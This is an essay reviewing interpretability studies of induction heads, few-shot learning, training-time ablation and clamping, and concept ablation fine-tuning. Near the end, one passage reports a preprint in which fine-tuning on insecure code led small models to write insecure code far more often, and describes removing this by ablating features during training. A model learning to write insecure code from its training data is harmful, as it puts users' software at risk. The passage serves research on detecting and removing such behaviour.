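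"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also describes heads in its largest model that pass the test for induction heads on random tokens but do more on other text. One attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was given lines such as "July bird" and "gray strawberry", with a numerical label for each combination of categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning. However, passing a test on random tokens doesn't show what a head does on other text. Causal scrubbing later showed that the standard account of induction heads was incomplete even in a two-layer model.

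Another reason for caution is that the score can't be a good measure of few-shot ability. After the sudden change, it was about 0.4 in nearly every model, whether the model had two layers or 13 billion parameters. But large models are much better than tiny ones at learning tasks from examples.

### Ablating induction heads in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy directly. They fed each model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score was its average attention from each token to the tokens that had followed the same token in earlier repeats. They mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of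 randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The tasks used made-up labels, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. In one, a sequence like "X H X H" gets the label "Foo" and a sequence without the pattern gets "Bar". In another, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing gives 50%. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B with ten examples in the prompt:

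| Task | Intact model | Top 3% ablated | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 52.9% | 58.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (V G M G V) | 80.4% | 50.7% | 52.3% | 71.5% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

Ablating only the top 1% of heads, about ten of 1,024, reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 59.7%. Crosbie and Shutova report that on ordinary language tasks, models with these heads ablated did little better with examples than without.

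The column for the blocked pattern comes from attention knockout. Crosbie and Shutova stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, rather than ablating the whole head. This alone caused 82% of the damage on the repetition task and 57% on the word categories. Knockout is better evidence of a role than ablation because it removes only the part of the head's behaviour that the hypothesis is about.

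The knockout evidence is still not conclusive. In a prompt such as "mango monkey: Foo", the label follows a colon. At the last colon, the tokens that followed earlier colons are exactly the labels, so the knockout stops the head from attending to the labels. This would impair any head that reads labels, regardless of how it locates them.

In all of these tasks, the right label also appears in the examples. The model has to work out which label applies, but it can then copy that label from the prompt. The results therefore don't cover cases where the answer is missing from the prompt.

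Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about which task the examples demonstrate (such as "give the capital"). They found that function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks. In fully trained models, a score like the one Olsson and colleagues used depended heavily on induction heads but predicted few-shot accuracy poorly.

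These findings don't necessarily contradict the ablations in Llama. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix-matching score alone, and some of those heads may also carry information about the task. Ablating random heads as a control can't rule that out.

Yin and Steinhardt also found signs that some heads have high prefix-matching scores early in training and turn into function-vector heads later. If so, induction heads could be essential for learning few-shot tasks even if they contribute little by the end, and ablating them in the finished model would not reveal this. But the evidence for such a transition is correlational, and testing it requires preventing induction heads from forming during training.

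### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a variant model by changing the training loss. Their method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the text. In "the cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "sat" is left out because "cat sat" has occurred before. The token remains in the model's input, but the model's prediction of it doesn't affect the loss.

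The standard model and the Hapax model each had a billion parameters and were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For the Hapax model, the rule left 31.7% of those tokens out of the loss.

The test for reduced copying gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens, followed by the same sequence without its last token, which the model had to predict. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the standard model's. In the standard model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly and passed 80% at some point. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 80%, and it took 1,800 steps to reach that score.

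Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 few-shot tasks that they call abstractive, where the model has to produce the answer instead of extracting it from the question. Each prompt had five examples. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples. They therefore ran every task a second time, using only examples whose answers differed from the right one.

| Tasks | Standard model | Hapax | Standard model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
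|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating a word (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the answer was excluded, the two models also began to improve at about the same point in training. Şahin and colleagues conclude that few-shot abilities can develop without the sudden formation of induction heads.

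The overall averages of 20.6% and 19.5% don't show how much the models differed on the three sentence tasks (sorting news by topic, answering common-sense questions and judging sentiment). On the other 31 tasks, the Hapax model was slightly ahead, at about 20% against 19%.

I think the Hapax rule explains most of this pattern, because it rewards suppressing copies as well as removing the reward for copying. The rule leaves a token out of the loss if it followed the same previous token earlier in the text. Among the tokens that still count, copying what came after the last "cat" is therefore never right, and the model can lower its loss by finding what followed "cat" before and making that token *less* likely.

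The Hapax model seems to have learned to do this to some extent. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token an induction head would have copied, compared with two in the standard model. Şahin and colleagues compare these heads to anti-induction heads. An anti-induction head still has to find the earlier occurrence, so the Hapax model kept part of what an induction head does and reversed its effect.

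A habit of avoiding repetition would hurt a model when the right label has already appeared in the examples, and help when it hasn't. In one task, the model has to name the instrument that a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. The Hapax model got 1.4% right, far less than the 25% or so it could expect from guessing. (The standard model got 23.9%, so it may not have learned the task either.)

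Excluding the correct answer from the examples reverses the standard model's advantage. If a task has two labels and we exclude the right one, all five examples have the wrong one, so a reasonable reader would also answer wrongly. On sentiment, the standard model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the Hapax model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. The result of 22.1% against 15.1% is therefore poor evidence that the Hapax model is better at few-shot learning, because it partly reflects how much each model tends to repeat labels.

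The fairest comparison is on tasks where excluding the answer makes almost no difference, because the answers rarely repeat. The Hapax model did better on average on both groups of such tasks, which are translation and tasks on word forms and meanings. For example, it correctly turned 78.2% of present-tense verbs into the past tense, compared with 55.3% for the standard model. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn such tasks with little copying. However, both models translated so poorly that the translation results add little to this evidence.

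Masking nearly a third of the tokens could have reduced copying by giving the model less to learn from. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained a control for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens masked at random. It copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. So the choice of tokens caused the drop in copying. However, they trained the control for only a quarter of the full run, and used it to compare copying and loss, not few-shot accuracy.

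That omission matters more for a stricter version of Hapax, which also left out near-repeats such as "National" with and without a space in front. The stricter rule left 52.5% of tokens out of the loss and reduced random copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the standard model's. The standard model may have needed some copying to learn these tasks, or the stricter model may have had too few tokens to learn from. A control with 52.5% of tokens left out at random would help distinguish between these explanations.

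Şahin and colleagues also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. The Hapax model averaged 25.2% and the other model 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. The Hapax model was again worse on all three sentence tasks in the ordinary version of the test.

The Hapax results agree with the ablation results on the earlier measure of in-context learning, the score that Olsson and colleagues used. This score rose suddenly in the standard model but not in the Hapax model. In two extra pairs of runs, it settled at about 0.42 in the standard models but stayed near zero and then became negative in the Hapax models. Part of this difference follows directly from the training method, because the Hapax models were not trained to predict repeated pairs, which are presumably more common late in a text.

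Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only positions where copying could not give the right token. The standard model's score no longer rose suddenly, and the two models' scores did not differ significantly. So the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues observed was mostly an improvement in copying. Their claim is well supported for the in-context learning they measured, but few-shot learning on abstractive tasks seems to be largely separate from it.

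The few-shot results also measure two different effects, which need not agree. Llama-3-8B lost accuracy when Crosbie and Shutova ablated its induction heads, which is a removal effect. The Hapax model's similar performance suggests that the training effect is small, at least for some tasks. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model, and ablating them reduced its few-shot accuracy, so these heads can develop without a full set of strong induction heads forming first.

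### Giving a model extra practice at copying

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, a model with more practice at copying might be better at it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct. They mixed snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Other variants reversed the second 20 tokens or used a mixture of both kinds of snippet. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

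They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each setting. Every variant had as many training steps as the standard model of the same size, so the compute was equal.

At the two smaller sizes, the models trained with snippets had induction heads two or three layers earlier than the standard models, and slightly more of them. According to the paper's abstract, the method reliably increases induction activity, but the opposite happened at the largest size, where the standard model had its strongest induction heads in earlier layers. It also had 12 heads with a positive score, compared with 6 in the best-performing variant.

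Accuracy did not improve consistently in any case. On 14 common benchmarks, the variants and the standard models scored about the same. At the largest size, the best variant scored 24.3% and the standard model 24.2%. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as choosing the first item in a list or capitalising a word, the standard model was clearly better at the largest size. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 21.8 to at least 25.8 in the smallest models and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

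Sabry and Belz next ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. No layer had more than 24 heads, so this should mean one head per layer, even in layers without a strong induction head. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the simpler few-shot tasks, with the change from ablating random heads in brackets.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
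|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| Forward snippets | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| Mixed snippets | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every model size, ablating the induction heads hurt the standard model most. Sabry and Belz attribute this to standard training concentrating induction in a few heads, whereas the snippets lead several heads to learn it, so the others can compensate when one is missing. They distinguish a mechanism that merely shows up in measurements from one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model's performance depends on it.

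The distinction is useful, but these ablations are rather noisy. Ablating random heads improved the smallest standard model by 17%, which is nearly as large as some of the effects it is meant to be compared with. Subtracting the effect of random ablation also changes the order of the models at 0.5 billion parameters, where the drop becomes 10.4 points for the standard model, 12.5 for mixed snippets and 14.1 for forward snippets. The standard model still has the largest drop at the other two sizes.

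Also, the model picks its answer from the prompt in only some of the 19 tasks, so an average over all of them can't show whether induction heads help with tasks like naming a capital city.

### Building a copying head into the model

Hapax removed most of the copying along with most of the strong induction heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained a variant that copies by another route, which helps to separate the ability from the heads that usually provide it. They added a copying head next to the layer that normally produces the model's predictions. The copying head spreads its attention over earlier positions and gives each token the total attention on all the places where it occurred. The model's final prediction is a mixture:

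p(token) = (1 − g) · p_output(token) + g · p_copy(token)

where g, between 0 and 1, is calculated afresh at each position. Suppose "sat" has occurred twice, and the copying head puts 0.5 of its attention on one occurrence and 0.2 on the other. If the usual output layer gives "sat" a probability of 0.1 and g is 0.4, the final probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. Nobody labels the positions where copying would help, so the model learns when to copy from the ordinary training loss.

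Models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters were trained with and without the copying head, using the same settings. With the head, the largest model that used ordinary attention reached the final loss of the version without it about 1.25 times faster. It averaged 63.06% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.45% for the version without the head.

Godey and Artzi measured copying by giving the models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. The models with a copying head and full attention predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length tested. The standard models got worse as the sequences grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the standard full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the second half, worse than the 10.8 it would have had if it gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

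Yet the models that copied better had fewer induction heads. At a length of 128 tokens, the models with a copying head had 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while the standard models had between 13 and 15. Godey and Artzi conclude that the copying head performs a function that standard models spread across many heads.

This is strong evidence that the number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies, but it doesn't show that losing induction heads made the model better. Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement mainly to the copying head's effect on training. They argue that the usual output layer passes only a small part of the training signal back to the rest of the network, and that the copying head provides a less restricted path. When they stopped gradients from passing back through the copying head, most of the benefit disappeared. The copying head also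 gave no improvement in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is too small for the output layer to restrict the signal in this way.

The count also doesn't show what the 4 remaining heads do. They could be important to the model or left over from early training, before the copying head worked well. To help find out, one could ablate them at several points in training and compare the damage with the damage from disabling the copying head.

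### Designing a variant model

A variant cannot match the standard model in every respect. The Hapax models processed the same text as the standard ones but learned from fewer of its tokens. The Bi-Induct models used the same compute, but the snippets replaced some natural text, which Sabry and Belz acknowledge may partly explain the models' worse performance. The copying head adds about 0.5% to the parameters and 3% to the compute at the largest size.

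A researcher has to decide which differences between the models could produce the result without the component, and train a control for each. The control for Hapax left out tokens at random. A similar control for Bi-Induct would use snippets of random tokens that never repeat, which would displace as much natural text without training the model to copy.

Researchers also need to verify that a variant suppresses what they meant to suppress. Before Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the attention pattern of induction heads. When they measured the penalty on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell as intended, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to get the information from a neighbouring position that the penalty did not cover. Anyone who checked only the attention pattern would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned its tasks without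 copying.

They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this led to three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as the training text rewarded copying, the model kept finding ways to do it. (Other researchers have clamped parts of the induction circuit during training, which gives more direct control than a penalty.)

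It is best to test both the behaviour and the internal pattern throughout training. At step 5,000, the Hapax model's accuracy at random copying was 86% below the standard model's, but by the end it was only 66% below. The Hapax model may have regained some of its ability to copy, possibly because parts of the mechanism are useful for other purposes. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, where a previous-token head had already formed, and patched it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads evidently tend towards prefix matching even with their random starting weights, as soon as information about previous tokens is available.

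Training several copies of each model is expensive, and most of these studies train too few. The main Hapax comparison has one run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues give margins of about half a percentage point for the overall averages, but these account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. The difference between 20.6% and 19.5% could therefore easily be due to chance.

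The difference in the number of induction heads is much better supported. In the two extra pairs of runs, which used different seeds, hardware and number formats, 8 and 9 heads passed the 80% mark in the standard models, compared with 1 and 2 in the Hapax models. Godey and Artzi trained with several seeds only at 135 million parameters, where the improvement in loss was at least 15 times the typical variation between seeds, but they counted induction heads in the models with 1.7 billion parameters.

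Even a variant with perfect controls may solve the task differently from the standard model. Şahin and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they ablated previous-token heads. Ablating the top two brought the standard model's accuracy close to zero, but did less damage to the Hapax model and even less to the stricter version. They take this to mean that the variants had learned a more distributed way of doing the tasks.

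The Hapax model's success is therefore evidence about what a network can learn without much copying, and only weak evidence about how the standard model does the same tasks. The ablation doesn't prove that the standard model uses induction for these tasks either, because removing previous-token heads may also disrupt the model's ability to join pieces of words into whole words. To separate the two effects, a researcher could use path patching in both models to remove the previous-token signal only from the inputs of the induction heads.

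## Intervening on components during training

A variant model usually differs from the standard one throughout training, so comparing the two doesn't show when the difference had its effect. Dropping positional embeddings partway through training did reveal the timing, because the final loss depended on the step at which they were removed. Researchers can make similarly timed changes to much smaller parts of a network, such as one operation of one attention head.

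In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks on sequences like "A 0 B 1 A". The letters stand for pictures of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The network has to give the label that followed the first "A", which is "0" here. The pairings change from sequence to sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

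The trained network was 99.99% accurate, and all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Ablating the strongest one reduced accuracy by about 1%, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. The researchers then retrained the network from the same starting weights, once for each second-layer head, with only that head switched on in the second layer. Every version reached the same near-perfect accuracy, but later in training than the full network. The extra heads had therefore sped up learning, although ablating most of them individually after training had almost no effect.

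A component can also be important to a trained network without having been necessary for learning the task. A network trained with only one second-layer head relies on that head almost entirely, so ablating it should ruin performance, but the network could have learned the task with any of the other seven heads instead.

### Checkpoints and interventions

Developers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can ablate a head at every checkpoint and see when the network came to depend on it. Each ablation is causal evidence about one checkpoint, but Singh and colleagues point out that the series is only correlational evidence about learning, because the ablations don't alter the training run. To find out whether one part was delaying another, a researcher has to change the first part during training and see how the second one learns.

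They illustrate the difference with a toy model, which also works with single numbers. Suppose a network outputs a × b × c, the right output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then increases a at the rate

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, bc is only 0.01, so a hardly moves. As b and c grow, a grows faster, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau. If we hold b and c at 1 throughout training, a grows at a rate of 1 − a, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

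| Training | Time for a to go from 0.1 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| b and c held at 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Now suppose we save checkpoints from the normal run and set b and c to 1 only when we measure the loss. The curve still has a plateau and a sudden drop, because a stayed small for as long as b and c did. We might conclude that a is something networks learn abruptly, when in fact the small values of b and c delayed its growth.

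### Clamping an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues split the induction circuit into five operations. On "A 0 B 1 A" they are:

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it.
2. The head copies what it finds there, so the position of "0" now also carries "A".
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. The query from the last "A" matches the key at "0".
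5. The head copies "0" to the output.

Clamping an operation means supplying its finished result on every training input, from the first step, while gradient descent trains the rest of the network. The researchers clamped activations in a network with one active second-layer head. To clamp the first two operations, for example, they gave the second layer "A A 0 B A" for computing where to attend and the original sequence for computing what to copy.

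| Operations clamped | What the clamp does | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Makes one first-layer head attend only to the previous token | Much the same shape |
| 1 and 2 | Supplies the previous token, as described above | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Makes the second-layer head attend only to the right label | Smooth from the start |
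| 5 and the value part of 3 | Uses the head's attention scores for the two labels as their logits | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Combines the second and fourth clamps | Closer to smooth |

They conclude that three parts must all work before the loss drops: fetching the previous token, matching the query to the key, and copying the label to the output. Researchers had mostly studied how the network finds the right token and assumed that copying it was easy.

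Changing the data tested this division between matching and copying. Adding classes of character made the network slower to learn matching but not copying, while adding labels made copying much harder but not matching. Each change delayed the drop in the full network's loss. If the clamps had only made the whole task easier, we would not expect them to separate the two delays so clearly.

A clamp can still change more than intended. The clamp on the first two operations keeps the previous and current tokens separate, whereas a real residual stream adds them together, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the task a bit easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, and they suspect that some of those heads normally help the network learn to copy. These experiments are easy to repeat at this scale, since an ordinary run took about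 seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

Singh and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler approach of freezing the first layer of a finished network and training a new second layer on top. They used first layers from three networks that had started from different random weights. All three layers fetched the previous token properly, but the new second layer learned much faster when it started from the same random weights as the network that had supplied the first layer.

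The likely reason is that a first layer can write the previous token along many directions in the residual stream, and training led it to use directions that suited the starting weights of its original second layer. A second layer with different starting weights has to learn to read from those directions. Freezing final weights therefore tests both whether the operation is available and whether its result is written in directions the next layer already tends to read.

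### Two strategies that share heads

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the same group then studied a network that learns one strategy and later replaces it. The network again sees two labeled characters and then a third to label. This time, each of 12,800 character classes keeps the same label throughout training, and one of the two examples always comes from the same class as the third character. The network can therefore copy the label from the matching example or learn which label belongs to each class.

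The network began by copying the label from the matching example. After much more training, it used a hybrid strategy, in which it remembered the right label for the character and looked for that label in the sequence, regardless of which character was next to it. Both strategies give the same answer on ordinary training sequences, so the researchers swapped the two labels in the examples to tell them apart. A network that copies from the matching example then gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label from training. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted from copying to the hybrid strategy.

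By combining weights from different checkpoints, the researchers showed that the second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition. When they put the final second layer on top of the first layer from each earlier checkpoint, the behaviour was much the same as in the original run, except at the very beginning. When they froze the first half of the network at one checkpoint and took the second half from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token switched to attending to their own position. The induction heads were therefore still present but were now part of a different strategy, and a series of ablations of those heads could easily have failed to reveal the switch.

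The final network also depends on its first layer more than the task requires. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut accuracy on a test of the hybrid strategy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing its contribution to the values cut accuracy to 59.3%. Yet a one-layer network can learn the same strategy. The second-layer heads apparently learned to get their information through the first layer and continued to do so in the final strategy.

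Singh and colleagues call the relation between the strategies "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition. They report that copying from the examples can't develop quickly by itself, and that the hybrid strategy helps it by slowly building the second layer that both use. The hybrid strategy later displaces copying. They also report that copying no longer faded when they changed the data so that the matching example and the character to be labelled were the same picture.

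### Vestigial structure

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at finished networks risk telling just-so stories. An internal structure may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything useful. She recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints.

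Ablating a structure in the trained network should show whether it affects the output now, as long as no other part compensates. Finding out whether it used to affect the output requires looking at its training history. In the 2024 induction network, for example, first-layer heads helped to reduce the loss early in training by writing directly to the output. By the end, cutting that direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.01%. The route is vestigial, but the second layer still needs the heads.

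In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra makes the stronger claim that even a large effect from removing a neuron at the end of training may be misleading, because the neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network. She gives the example of image classifiers, which often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. She says performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though they look essential.

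That result shows that the network could learn without selective neurons and did better without them, but not that the ordinary network had stopped using them. The finished classifier might depend on them heavily, just as the two-layer network depends on a first layer that its strategy doesn't require. "Vestigial" is a confusing word for such a part, because a tailbone does little now, whereas this part would be doing a lot of work that another arrangement could do better.

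### Suppressing syntactic attention

Saphra and her co-authors tested a structure that might have been vestigial in this way. Google's BERT is a masked language model, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden at random in a text. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in a phrase such as "building ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "building".

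Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, first followed ordinary training runs. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The order suggests that the attention made the grammar possible, but both could have depended on something else. So they added a term to the training loss:

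total loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

For each pair of grammatically linked words, the term includes the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ discourages attention between these words, a negative λ encourages it, and setting λ to zero partway through training ends the intervention.

| Schedule | Result |
|---|---|
| No interference | Syntactic attention appears suddenly, then grammatical ability |
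| Encouraged throughout | Better predictions early on, but a worse model later |
| Suppressed throughout | Briefly ahead of the other two, then worse; complex grammar does not develop |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | Better than normal even after grammar has developed, though not significantly so after longer training |
| Suppressed until after about step 6,000 | Worse than normal, and syntactic attention stays blocked long after the penalty ends |

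The fully suppressed model's loss dropped at around step 6,000, earlier than the normal model's. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the model had found another strategy, one that normally competes with syntactic attention. Lifting the penalty during that change produced the worst results.

Models that could not develop syntactic attention did not learn complex grammar, so it was not vestigial. But having more of it, or having it sooner, was no advantage, and a short delay even helped for a while. Ablating the heads in the finished model could have shown that they were in use, but not that the model did better without them for the first 3,000 steps.

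The claim of necessity goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. The penalty applies to attention between linked words in any head, so it removes a source of information as well as a specialised structure. A model kept from attending to a verb's subject will probably struggle with agreement, however its heads are organised. But penalising attention doesn't always impair behaviour in this way. The model that Şahin and colleagues penalised for induction-style attention continued to copy by other means.

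Comparing ordinary training runs would have wrongly suggested that syntactic attention does not matter for grammar. In the interview, Saphra recommends training several networks from different random weights and checking whether those with more of a structure are also better at the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found no such correlation between syntactic attention and grammar. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, and every ordinary run had enough. They saw some support for this in the models they had encouraged to develop it, whose grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had finished growing.

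### Roles that move between heads

The heads that support a behaviour can change during training even if the behaviour does not. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )", at 154 checkpoints. Their score is the logit of the right closing bracket minus the logit of a wrong one. The table shows how much the score fell when they set one head to zero. A negative number means removing the head raised the score.

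| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 7.4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| 7.5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Heads 7.4 and 7.5 each helped at some point, but by step 32,000 the model did better without either of them. Only head 7.2 still made a clear positive contribution at the end. The effect of head 7.4 changed sign three times in five checkpoints, so head 7.2 did not simply take over from the others. These results come from ablating saved checkpoints on one artificial task, so they can't show whether head 7.2 would have developed if head 7.4 had never helped.

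The effect of removing a head can change during training even if the head itself does not. Ji and colleagues studied a related quantity, how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in a component's weights. By mixing weights from neighbouring checkpoints, they attributed 21% of the change in that quantity to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier parts of the network and 44% to later ones. If removal effects behave similarly, much of the change seen for heads 7.4 and 7.5 may have come from changes in other parts of the network.

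Ablating heads one at a time can be misleading about how a layer changes during training. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the model's first layer lowered the score by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33. The layer's joint effect had fallen by almost half, but single ablations alone would have suggested that the layer had become far more important, because the heads had stopped compensating for one another's removal. The intact model's score was nearly the same at both points.

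Even when a head and a behaviour develop together, the behaviour may not depend entirely on the head. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows heads that lower the score of a repeated name, in a task where the model has to prefer the other name. This suppression is weak when the model performs worst and strong by the time it has recovered. In the mature model with 160 million parameters, mean-ablating its suppression head cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose the right name 78% of the time. With the same ablation, the model with one billion parameters chose correctly 99% of the time.

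### Ablating a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset chosen to teach it something specific. A researcher who suspects the model will rely on a certain concept can delete that concept's direction throughout fine-tuning and see what the model learns without it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) works this way.

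The deletion uses the same formula as ordinary directional ablation, a′ = a − (v·a)v, but now it also affects the gradients. Suppose a later weight matrix W reads a′ and computes Wa′. If g is the gradient of the loss at that result, the gradient for W is ga′ᵀ. Applied to the deleted direction, it gives

(ga′ᵀ)v = g(a′·v) = 0

because a′ has no part along v. Fine-tuning therefore leaves W's response to v as it was. The gradient that passes back to earlier layers has no part along v either, so it doesn't push them to write more or less of the concept at that point. (This is exact for plain gradient descent. The usual optimisers rescale each weight's update separately, which can let some of the direction back in.) As with ordinary directional ablation, the concept can also return at a layer where nobody deletes it.

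Intervening on a direction during training differs from ablating it afterwards, as a small example shows. Suppose two cues, s and t, always appear together in the fine-tuning data, and the model should output 1 when they are present. The model computes w₁s + w₂t, with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent updates both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5.

| Model | Output with only s present | Output with only t present |
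|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same model, with s ablated afterwards | 0 | 0.5 |
| s ablated during fine-tuning, then restored | 0 | 1 |

Ablating s after fine-tuning shows that the model gets half of its response from s. Ablating s during fine-tuning shows that the model can learn the whole response from t. If the model had failed to learn the response, that would suggest that s was the only usable cue, or at least the only one it could learn to use with that much training.

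*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a preprint, compares ablating features in a language model during fine-tuning with ablating them afterwards. Enkhbayar fine-tuned small models on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it. The models then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% without fine-tuning. Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to find four features that were active when a model wrote such code. Setting them to zero while the model was writing left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%.

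Enkhbayar concludes that other circuits compensate for the missing features within a single run, and that only training can remove the behavior. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The 0% rate is lower than the 16.7% of a model never trained on the insecure code, so the procedure must have done more than stop the model from learning from that code. Enkhbayar doesn't specify the data for this second fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning on secure code might have had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on the same data with four random features set to zero would be a good control.

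### When the finished network is enough

One could object that predicting what a finished model will do requires none of this history, since two networks with identical weights give identical outputs on every input, however they got those weights. In the Gradient essay, Saphra partly agrees, granting that some claims can be made without observing training, such as the claim that a neuron is active when the input has a certain property.

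The reply is correct, though limited, and it also applies to further training. The next update depends on the present weights, the next batch of data and any running averages the optimiser keeps, not on how the weights came about. In the 2025 induction network, for instance, swapping the labels in the examples shows which strategy the final network uses, without any need for earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints are still useful because someone who had watched one strategy replace another would know to run this test.

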